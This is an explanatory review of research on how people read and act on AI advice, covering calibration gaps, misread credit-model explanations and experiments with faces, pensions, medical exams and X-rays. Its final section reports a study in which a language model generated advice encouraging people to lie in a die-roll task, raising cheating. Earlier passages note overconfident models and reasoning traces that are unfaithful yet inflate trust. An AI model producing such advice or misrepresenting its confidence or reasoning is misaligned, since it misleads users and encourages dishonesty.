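AI answers often contain no hedge for readers to interpret. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked three small open models the same trivia questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the share of its replies that did not contradict that answer, then compared this with how decisive the answer sounded. On their scale, 1 means that the wording matches the confidence perfectly and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and only 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express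 their uncertainty. Even a reader who knew exactly what every hedge meant would learn almost nothing from these models' wording about which answers to doubt.

### How much confidence readers place in an answer

Real AI answers come with explanations, and readers judge the whole text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration gap, the difference between a model's confidence in an answer and readers' confidence in it. In the two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each judged answers to 40 questions.

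A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. For multiple-choice exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own short answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's answer with its explanation, but not the probabilities, and then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

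The study scored the model's confidence and the readers' confidence in two ways. The first, calibration error, is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. If answers that people rated at 90% were right 60% of the time, the error at that level is 30 points. The second is the chance that a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, which is the same ranking measure behind the sepsis model's headline accuracy. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

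| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Ranking a correct answer above a wrong one** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers, usual explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
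| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With the usual explanations, the readers' calibration error exceeded the model's by 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and 2 for GPT-4o mini. On the exam questions, readers erred mainly by believing the models too much. Readers who thought they knew a subject well judged the answers no better than the others did.

The choice of questions probably makes readers look worse at judging AI answers than they would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but on 85% of the larger set they came from. A participant who assumed 85% accuracy would have been right about the larger set but would have overestimated the model on the chosen questions. This effect is weaker for GPT-3.5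 (55% against 63%) and nearly disappears for PaLM 2 (50% against 51%), the model for which readers' calibration was worst. The choice of questions also doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when the models' internal confidence scores separated them fairly well.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at picking out the right answers. In the second experiment, 179 participants read answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Confidence rose with each step up in length, but the score for picking out right answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version. People who can explain an answer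 at length usually know more about it, and readers may have assumed the same of the AI. In this experiment, length depended on an instruction to the model, so it was no guide to whether an answer was right.

Readers had the least confidence in answers that said "I am not sure", more in those that said "I am somewhat sure" and the most in those that said "I am sure". This suggests that having the model choose its phrase according to its internal confidence could help.

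Steyvers and colleagues simulated that remedy from their existing data rather than testing it in a separate experiment. They kept only the judgments where the phrase a participant happened to see matched the model's confidence. In the simulation, matched wording closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and about half of it for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o mini, readers' judgments were better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

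These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points, a smaller improvement on 26.4. Another 81 people read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less confident, and the results were similar.

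It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the phrases, because asking a model to sound unsure can make its reasoning worse. One short explanation began by doubting answer A, which was correct, and ended by giving D as the correct answer. A reader who lost confidence in it may have been reacting to the confused reasoning rather than to the phrases.

### What has changed with newer models

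GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are far behind the models people use now. Better accuracy alone could shrink the calibration gap, though spotting the wrong answers is a harder problem. A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct badly overestimates a model that is right 50% of the time, but is about right on a model that is right 90% of the time, even if the reader is no better at reading the answers.

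Much of the newer work measures the confidence that models state in words or numbers, but doesn't test how readers interpret it. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Their confidence changed less than their accuracy as questions became harder, so answers given with the same stated confidence are less likely to be right on hard questions than on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two models were better calibrated than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones.

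The mismatch can be much larger at the edge of what a model can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10% of the problems. Part of that gap comes from the selection, since picking problems with high estimates will include many that the model has overrated. The estimates were still useful for ranking, because they tended to be higher for the problems it solved. A mathematician could sensibly use them to decide which problem to try first, but would misread them by expecting six successes in ten.

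*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested readers who had no means of checking the answers. Some groups saw reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many recent models display, and others saw explanations that a model had written after answering. Both kinds of text made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with longer explanations. Readers often take a reasoning trace for a record of how the model reached its answer, although there is evidence that such traces do not faithfully represent the computation.

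### Explanations that readers stretch too far

Systems that score people, such as credit models, often come with charts that explain a score. Readers can understand everything on such a chart and still draw a conclusion it does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person studied three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time.

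| Explanation | What it shows | What participants also took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How far each fact about the applicant pushed the score up or down | Which way to change a fact to improve the score (4 of 9) |
| Counterfactual | The smallest set of changes that would have produced a different score | Which facts mattered most to the current score (7 of 9) |
| Response curve | How this applicant's score would move if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same | Which facts mattered most to the current score (9 of 9); how other applicants' scores would move (9 of 9) |

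The interviewers asked participants the same four questions about every explanation: which three facts had mattered most, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt, whether the score would rise if that fact's value increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four. Participants also described how they had arrived at each answer, which let the interviewers tell sound inferences from lucky guesses.

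One participant saw that three facts had counted against the applicant and concluded that their values were too low and needed to go up. Raising the value might help if the fact is the share of bills paid on time, but not if it is the number of missed payments, which counts against an applicant when it is too high. The chart shows that a fact lowered the score, but not how changing that fact would affect the score.

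The interviewers asked nine participants to predict a second applicant's score from the explanations given for the first, to test whether people turn one case into a general rule. All nine assumed that the same trends would apply. But the model was a neural network, which can treat applicants differently. For example, another year of credit history might help an applicant with a short record but not one with a long record.

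Readers can also mistake a factor that affects the model's score for a cause of the outcome itself. Suppose a sepsis model raises a patient's score when a doctor orders a blood test for infection. The order could rank first on the importance chart, and cancelling it would lower the score without making the patient any safer. Xuan and colleagues asked only about the model's scores, so their results don't show how often people make this mistake.

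Their online study had 316 participants, of whom 108 saw either importance charts or response curves with only a short note on what the explanation communicates. They answered ten questions about two new applicants and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation" for any of them. That was the correct choice for six of the ten. People with importance charts chose it on those six 28.7% of the time, and people with response curves 16.4%. On the four questions that could be answered from the explanations, the two groups scored about 68% and 76% respectively. A comprehension test with only answerable questions would have missed most of the misunderstanding.

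The test probably overstates the error rate, because people expect test questions to have answers and some of the supposed errors were reasonable guesses. A fact with a steep curve, for example, often does matter a great deal. But participants also asked unanswerable questions of their own. In other groups, they could ask a chatbot about the explanation in front of them, and by the researchers' automated count, 77.5% of their questions could not be answered from that explanation. Technical training may not solve the problem, since Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found widespread misuse of such explanation tools among data scientists.

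### Stated understanding and the understanding people act on

Many studies ask people whether they understand an explanation but do not test whether they do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations of charts raised people's ratings of their understanding and their trust. The people whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust, which would be unjustified if they were wrong about how well they understood.

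Self-ratings can also miss an improvement in understanding. Xuan and colleagues tested a chatbot that corrects misreadings. With its help, readers of importance charts recognised 66% of unanswerable questions as unanswerable, up from 29%, but their ratings of how easy the chart was to understand did not change significantly.

Asking for a probability is a better test, but a better probability need not lead to a better choice. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. Wording matched to the model's confidence improved their estimates of how likely the model was to be right, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of independent knowledge, and the structure of the task supports that explanation. If the model's answer has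 a 40% chance of being right, the other three options average 20% each, so a person who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer. Lowering her estimate from 80% to 40% gives her no reason to change her answer, though it could have mattered if she had been able to look the answer up.

The rearrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed suggest that people may not use the probability they report, even when their decision should depend on it. A survey can also prompt people to form an interpretation they didn't already have. For example, a clinician who glances at "high risk" between patients may never put a number on it until a researcher asks her for one.

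## Experiments on how AI advice changes choices

How people interpret AI advice affects outcomes only if it changes what they do. Researchers can measure that change by comparing people's answers with and without the advice. Four recent experiments did this using face photographs, pension portfolios, medical exam questions and chest X-rays. People responded to the advice in all four, but it is much harder to tell whether those who ignored it, or changed their answers in the wrong direction, had misunderstood it.

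### Advice with no number attached

*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, by Matthew Kovach, Daniel Martin and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, tests almost the simplest advice an AI can give. In the experiment, 377 US residents each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then gave either the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The bonus depended on one estimate picked at random from before or after the advice, so participants had a financial reason to answer carefully both times.

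The advice was right for 76% of the photographs. If an estimate above 50% counts as a judgment of "over 21", participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. They would have done better by always following the advice, but they left their estimate unchanged in 79% of rounds. The average size of the change depended on their initial estimate.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Message | Average move towards the message |
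|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | 29 points |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | 8 points |
| 90% or more | Over 21 | under 1 point |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | 20 points |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | 8 points |
| 10% or less | Under 21 | about 1 point or less |

People changed their estimates most when the message contradicted a confident view, less when it contradicted a mild one, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident one. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid estimated that, on average, people did not change their estimates after "More likely Over 21" if they were already above about 62%, or after "More likely Under 21" if they were already below about 31%. Fewer than half of the participants showed clear cut-offs in their own answers, so the averages combine people who responded in different ways.

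A person may stop at such a cut-off because she only checks whether her estimate agrees with the message. If she already thinks there is a 70% chance that someone is over 21, "more likely over 21" may seem to add nothing. But an independent second opinion that agrees with hers is also evidence. The AI gave the "Over 21" message for about 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so the message multiplies the odds by 2.75. If the AI's errors were independent of hers, this would raise her estimate from 70% to 87%.

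The correct increase is somewhat smaller, because she and the AI looked at the same photograph and their errors may overlap. Participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of photographs, and would have agreed on about 56% if their errors had been independent. This overlap is modest, so someone who stays at 70% is probably ignoring useful information.

### Why Bayes' rule fits badly

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so a message of fixed strength should move a person most when she is undecided and least when she is nearly certain. Participants did the opposite when the message contradicted them. Grether's version of the rule also fails to predict this. Its best-fitting exponents were 0.78 for the prior odds and 0.51 for the evidence, with a slight lean towards "over 21".

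A simpler rule fitted best overall. After "More likely Over 21", a person whose estimate is below 68% moves 41% of the way to 68%, and anyone already above 68% keeps their estimate. The researchers fitted this rule separately, so its cut-off differs from the 62% above. The predictions below follow from the published estimates.

| First estimate | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule with exponents | Cut-off rule | Participants, roughly |
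|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | 69% | 62% | 54% | 53% |
| 70% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 70% |

Another rival, the contraction rule, moves every estimate a fixed share of the way towards a single number, which for the "Over 21" message is 30% of the way to 85%. This produces large changes in confident estimates, but it also implies that someone at 95% who hears the AI agree with her will drop to 92%, which people don't do.

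Overall, the version of Bayes' rule with exponents captured 42% of the variation in responses that any rule could have predicted, while the contraction rule captured 91% and the cut-off rule 95%. But the exponent version fitted roughly a third of participants better than the cut-off rule did.

Moving from 0% to 30% breaks Bayes' rule, since no evidence can shift a probability of zero, but a person who reports 0% may not actually believe it. Half of all first estimates took four seconds or less, and someone who drags a slider to the end in a hurry might correct herself on a second look whatever the AI says. No group revised their estimates without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the 29-point move was self-correction. The ranking of the rules still held when the researchers allowed a reported 0% or 100% to stand for a less extreme belief.

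### Telling people how accurate the AI is

About half of the participants read in the instructions that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans. With every message, they also saw that the AI recognises people over 21 about 83% of the time and people under 21 about 70% of the time. These participants revised their estimates in almost the same way as the uninformed group, and their final accuracy was no different.

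The accuracy figures barely changed what people believed. In a survey at the end, the informed group put the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed group put it at 67%. The experiment therefore shows that this way of giving the information had little effect, but leaves open whether accuracy figures would matter if people took in the 76%.

The two rates are also easy to misread. The 83% rate is the share of people over 21 whom the AI recognises as over 21, but a participant who has just seen the message "Over 21" needs to know how often that message is right. For this set of photographs, "Over 21" was right 73% of the time and "Under 21" 80% of the time, so the message with the lower advertised rate was more reliable. Informed participants believed the opposite, estimating 71% for "Over 21" and 62% for "Under 21". Uninformed participants made the same mistake, with estimates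 of 65% and 58%, so the advertised rates may not have caused the mistake, but they didn't correct it.

### How much of the advice reaches the choice

Many people ask for advice on questions with no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with a pension. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI advice influenced this kind of choice. Their participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then change their allocation.

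Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio that put 30% into one of the riskiest products, while the other half saw a conservative portfolio spread over ten products. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, had produced these portfolios from the same table of returns and risks. Participants knew only that an AI had made the recommendation.

Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. Pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average final positions on that line, adjusted for their starting positions. It would be 100% if everyone copied the advice and 0% if everyone ignored it. They estimated it at 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%.

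The same comparison works for any feature of the portfolios. The aggressive recommendation had an expected annual return 3.1 percentage points higher than the conservative one, and people who saw it ended up with portfolios whose expected return was 1.2 points higher than the other group's, a pass-through of 39%. Pass-through for volatility was 34%. The advice changed how much risk people took, but the groups did not differ detectably in return per unit of risk. An employer that chose one of these models over the other for its staff would change how much risk they take, probably without meaning to.

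Random assignment addresses a problem that the face experiment left open, which is that people may change their choices just because they reconsider them. If people tend to become bolder when they reconsider a portfolio, they will do so in both groups, and the tendency cancels out when the groups are compared. In all, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, 95% of those moved towards the advice they had seen, and on average the revisers went about half of the way. These figures don't compare the two groups, so some of that movement might have happened without the advice. The two recommendations also had features in common, so people who moved towards one often ended up closer to the other.

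Half of each group also saw a short paragraph explaining how the portfolio balanced growth against stability. Pass-through was 41% with this explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a 4-point reduction to a 22-point increase, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

Pass-through measures how far people follow advice, which is weak evidence of whether they understood it. The 37% figure also comes from two particular portfolios and a single decision about imaginary savings, though participants could earn up to 30,000 won depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

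### When correct advice precedes a wrong answer

The cases mentioned earlier, in which people dropped a correct answer after reading an analysis that supported it, come from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The researchers recruited 162 people online who said they had medical training, and each answered about six questions from the US medical licensing exam. After choosing an answer, participants read an analysis that one of eight AI models had written in advance, and could then change their answer.

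The advice raised average accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones for every model. With GPT-5.1, 25.6% of answers changed from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. The rate of harmful changes averaged 2.8% across the eight models, ranging from 0% with Gemini-2.5-Pro to 6.6% with a small variant of Llama.

In 19 cases, the participant started with the correct answer and switched to a wrong one, even though the model's answer was also correct. The published rates imply that these cases made up more than half of all harmful changes. The participants can't have been following bad advice, unless they mistook which answer the AI supported. Cheng and colleagues attribute harmful changes largely to wording that triggers cognitive biases, but there are at least two other explanations.

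One is the content of the analyses. A participant who dropped a correct answer about cervical cancer said that a phrase about the disruption of "normal cell cycle regulation" had made another option look right. The researchers class this as anchoring, meaning that the reader fixed on a salient cue. A drier sentence with the same fact in it might have sent the participant to the same wrong option. Another participant had correctly relied on a patient's report of good hearing, then switched because the analysis suggested that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The researchers class this as loss aversion, but the suggestion was an extra medical claim as well as a way of putting things. (Either participant may have read an analysis whose own answer was wrong, so these two may not be among the 19.)

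The analyses could also be unclear about which option the model favoured. The researchers' prompt asked the models to recommend treatments, even though many of the questions asked for a diagnosis or a mechanism. One question asked which of five viruses had made a boy ill at summer camp. The analysis by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave general diagnoses such as "viral pharyngitis" and then discussed treatments. A reader could easily miss that the model's answer matched her own.

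The remaining explanation is that participants had second thoughts. People who get fewer than half of the questions right are often guessing, and may change their answers when given the chance. Participants dropped 19 correct answers that the AI had supported, or 5.6% of such answers. If they would have dropped as many after simply rereading the question, the AI's wording did not cause the changes. The experiment could not test this because it had no group that answered twice without AI. Participants also changed 32 wrong answers to the correct one after the model had given a wrong answer, so they were not just following the model's conclusion. Those changes could have come from useful facts in the model's mistaken analysis or from second thoughts.

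Participants explained their choices after seeing the correct answer, so their explanations don't settle the matter. Those who had just learned that they gave up a right answer had a motive to blame the AI. The researchers found "authority bias" in 58.9% of the explanations they coded, meaning that the participant deferred to the AI as a reliable source. Deferring to a model that is right 87% of the time is hardly a bias for a person who is right 46% of the time. Deference also can't explain the 19 cases if those participants knew which answer the model supported.

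To measure how much wording matters, researchers would need one group that answers twice without advice and others that read the same claims in different words. Cheng and colleagues varied wording in this way only with simulated readers. Their human experiment provides good evidence that people sometimes abandon a correct answer even after reading correct advice, but only weak evidence that rhetoric is the cause.

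### Radiologists who count the same X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared how the same radiologists assessed the same cases with and without AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's probability for each possible finding, or with both. In one version, 33 radiologists assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In another, 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 never saw the same patient twice.

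The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own assessments moved closer to them but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

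The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI advice improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It reduced accuracy when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent. A rational radiologist with correct beliefs about the AI would not lose accuracy on average in either case.

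Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes combined. One is that radiologists underweight the AI's evidence. In the best-fitting version of Grether's rule, the AI's evidence has an exponent of 0.26 and the radiologist's own estimate has an exponent of 0.88. In the earlier sepsis example, an independent alert should have raised the clinician's estimate from 30% to 77%. With these exponents, her estimate would rise only to 45%.

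Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who gives her own information full weight and the AI's too little never decides worse than she would have without the AI, because she still adjusts her judgement in the right direction, only by too little. Underweighting alone therefore can't explain the harm. The other mistake that fits the data is treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own judgement, when both come from the same X-ray.

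A radiologist who mistakes the AI's estimate for fresh evidence can revise her own in the wrong direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients have a certain condition. She sees a faint shadow on a scan and estimates a 40% chance of disease, while the AI's estimate from the same shadow is 30%. If the two are equally skilled and have no other information, she has reason to lower her estimate slightly, perhaps to 35%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats it as fresh evidence of disease, she will raise her estimate. Even with the low weight that radiologists gave the AI, it rises to about 50%.

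The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, those who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, while a reader who allowed for the overlap would have reported lower ones. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which is evidence against the explanation that fear of liability made them reluctant to do so. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Individuals also varied widely, and 48% of radiologists improved when they had the AI.

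*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports a similar problem with clinical history, which the AI in these studies does not see. Without AI, the history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw an AI prediction, they ended up furthest from the benchmark in those same cases. The history should help somewhat less when radiologists can read the image better, but its benefit fell by about 2.6 times as much as a Bayesian benchmark would justify. Agarwal and colleagues found no such interaction on average, which could still be true if the harm is concentrated in cases that depend on the history. The two studies are very similar and may share data, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

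### Telling misreading from stubbornness

Someone who gives advice too little weight may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and trusted their own judgment more. A single decision can't show which. Suppose the message "more likely over 21" is right 80% of the time. Two people each think there is a 20% chance that the person in a photograph is over 21, and both go to 50% after hearing the message. One misread it as meaning 60% and moved three-quarters of the way there. The other correctly took it to mean 80% and moved half of the way.

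Their answers differ when both start from another estimate, such as 60%. The person who takes the message to mean 60% then has no reason to move, while the one who takes it to mean 80% goes up to 70%. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid could therefore use the 160 photographs to estimate two numbers for each participant. The first is the cut-off at which the message stops having any effect, which roughly measures what the message means to her. The second is the share of the distance to that cut-off that she covers, which measures how much she defers to the message.

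The survey answers fit this interpretation. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher covered about 3.4 points more of the distance, and those with more confidence in their own judgement covered less. Neither belief was clearly related to the cut-off. So trust seems to affect how much weight people give the message more than what they take it to mean. However, the cut-off is an imperfect measure of meaning, because someone at 70% who privately moves to 72% may not bother to touch the slider. Her answers would then look the same as those of someone who found nothing new in the message.

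Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid suggest a more direct method, which is to ask participants what "more likely" means mathematically before they see a photograph. A researcher could then work out what each participant should have done if her reading had been correct. If she did that and was still wrong, her error came from misreading the message. If she did something else, she either discounted the advice or combined it badly with what she already knew. None of the four experiments collected a numerical reading of each message in advance.

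| Experiment | Comparison that allows for second thoughts | When the researchers asked about the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | After all 160 photographs |
| Pensions | Random assignment to one of two portfolios | After the final choice |
| Medical exam | None | After the correct answer appeared |
| X-rays | Readings with and without AI | Comprehension test before, survey after |

Experimenters can also keep the wording of advice the same and change only its supposed source, so that any difference in people's choices comes mainly from trust. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice labelled "human" or "AI", and when Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid reanalysed the data, they found that people made similar revisions under both labels. If experimenters instead change the wording but keep the source and the information the same, a difference in choices points to how people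 read the advice. This second kind of experiment is needed for the 19 exam cases.

The direction of a mistake can reveal more than its size. Someone who discounts advice moves too little or not at all, but a radiologist who raises her estimate when the AI's figure should have lowered it has responded to the advice and got its implication backwards. By the definition used here, she has misread the AI if she thinks its prediction rests on separate evidence. But she may know that it rests on the same X-ray and not know how to allow for that. The radiologists had learned in training that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI or understood it and reasoned badly.

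Some participants in the pension experiment seem to have misread the AI's advice. 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong revised as much as everyone else but closed only 14% of the gap between their portfolio and the recommendation, compared with 26% for other participants. They may have followed the advice less because they misjudged it. But Choi and colleagues asked the question after the final choice, when participants who had decided against the advice had a reason to think well of their own portfolios.

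## Deliberate and self-serving misreading

The pension savers who wrongly rated their own portfolios above the AI's gained a comfortable reason not to follow its advice. Readers can also bend advice for practical gain. A manager who has already decided to reject an applicant can cite a middling score as the reason. A doctor who fears a complaint can follow an alert she doubts, so that some of the blame falls on the software if the patient does badly. Vague advice also lets people act selfishly without thinking of themselves as selfish, an effect economists studied well before chatbots gave advice.

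### Not wanting to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, participants could see that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1, while taking $5 would give the stranger $5. About three in four took the $5. In another version, participants saw only their own payments. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and participants could click a button to find out for free. Nearly half didn't click. When the stranger's payments were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten participants took the $5.

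Someone who hasn't clicked can easily defend taking the $6, because the stranger gets $3 on average either way, but the decision not to click is harder to defend. A few participants may have been in a hurry, but many people who would have shared if they had known the consequences evidently preferred not to know them.

AI advice often leaves similar room for self-serving misreading. A consultant who wants the last intensive-care bed for his patient can treat a "high risk" alert as a diagnosis with a clear conscience, as long as he never asks how often the alert is right.

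### How to tell the kinds of misreading apart

An experimenter can separate accidental, self-serving and deliberate misreading by keeping the message the same and varying what the reader stands to gain from it. She then pays readers for an accurate private report of what the message means. Suppose that one in seven sepsis alerts is correct, about 14%, and that a randomly chosen half of the doctors will get a scarce bed for their patient if colleagues take the alert seriously. With invented numbers, doctors might give these answers when asked how often such alerts are right:

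| Kind of misreading | Nothing at stake, in public | Bed at stake, in public | Bed at stake, in private and paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Self-serving | 14% | 40% | 40% |
| Deliberate | 14% | 40% | 14% |

If a doctor misreads AI advice by accident, the misreading doesn't depend on what she wants. If the misreading is self-serving, it changes with what she stands to gain or lose, and she keeps it in private because she believes it. If it is deliberate, she drops it when she has a reason to be truthful and no colleague to persuade.

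The payment has to reward accuracy about the alert's track record. If it rewarded accuracy about the patient, a doctor could properly answer 40% because of something she had seen at the bedside. Payment can also change the belief it is meant to measure. A doctor who sincerely believed 40% might think harder once money depended on her answer and arrive at 14%, which would make her look like a liar. One way to avoid this mistake is to record her private reading before she learns that a bed is at stake. If she reads the alert correctly in private both before and after learning this, but gives colleagues a higher figure, she is exaggerating deliberately.

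The experimenter also has to ask people how they read the advice, because a change in stakes can justify acting differently on the same reading. Under the treatment threshold given earlier, c / (b + c), a doctor who has more to lose from a missed infection should treat at a lower probability. So if people follow advice more when more is at stake, that doesn't show that they read it differently. Most research on motivated use of AI advice measures what people do, which makes a motive easier to identify than a misreading.

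### Following advice when it fits

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence, in which people follow advice that agrees with what they already believe and discount the rest. Their Dutch participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance. The prediction contradicted other evidence in the file, and the researchers told participants it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias.

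In a study of 904 citizens, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern in a further study of 1,345 civil servants. They ran that study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. This is plausible, but officials may differ from citizens in other ways, or the result among citizens may have been partly chance. Two studies are too few to decide between these explanations.

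In another experiment in the Netherlands, police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and that explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. The experiment tested agreement with professional judgement rather than with ethnic stereotypes, so it supports the general idea of selective adherence but does not replicate the result for teachers.

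Selective adherence can occur even when everyone reads the advice correctly. Suppose a warning triples the odds that a teacher is performing badly, and an official acts on any probability above 50%. If her initial estimate for one teacher is 20%, the warning raises it to 43% and she does nothing. If a stereotype makes her initial estimate for another teacher 40%, the same warning raises it to 67% and she acts. She has given the warning the same meaning and weight both times. Her prejudice affects her initial estimate, so teaching her what the warning means would not remove it. A researcher could find out whether she also misreads the warning by asking her how strong it is as evidence against each teacher.

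### Advice as a licence to lie

In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues studied advice that participants had a financial reason to welcome. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a six, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5.

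Most participants first read short advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of it, and the researchers had generated the rest with GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 that they trained further on the human-written advice. The table shows the results for participants who did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
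|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| For honesty, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| For honesty, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| For lying, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| For lying, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| *Expected if everyone were honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

Without advice, participants exaggerated by about half a point on average. AI advice to lie more than doubled the exaggeration, to 1.09 points. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, although there was exaggeration for it to reduce. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice did not weaken its effect, and reports after AI advice to lie averaged 4.61. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main results. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

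These participants had probably understood the advice. They acted on it when it suited them and ignored it when it didn't, which fits the idea that people use advice as an excuse. But they may also have used advice to lie as information about how other people behave. When participants knew the source, those who had read advice to lie rated lying in the task as more justifiable (41 against 28 out of 100) and more common (76 against 67) than those who had read advice to be honest. Participants gave these ratings after the die roll, so the ratings may themselves be excuses.

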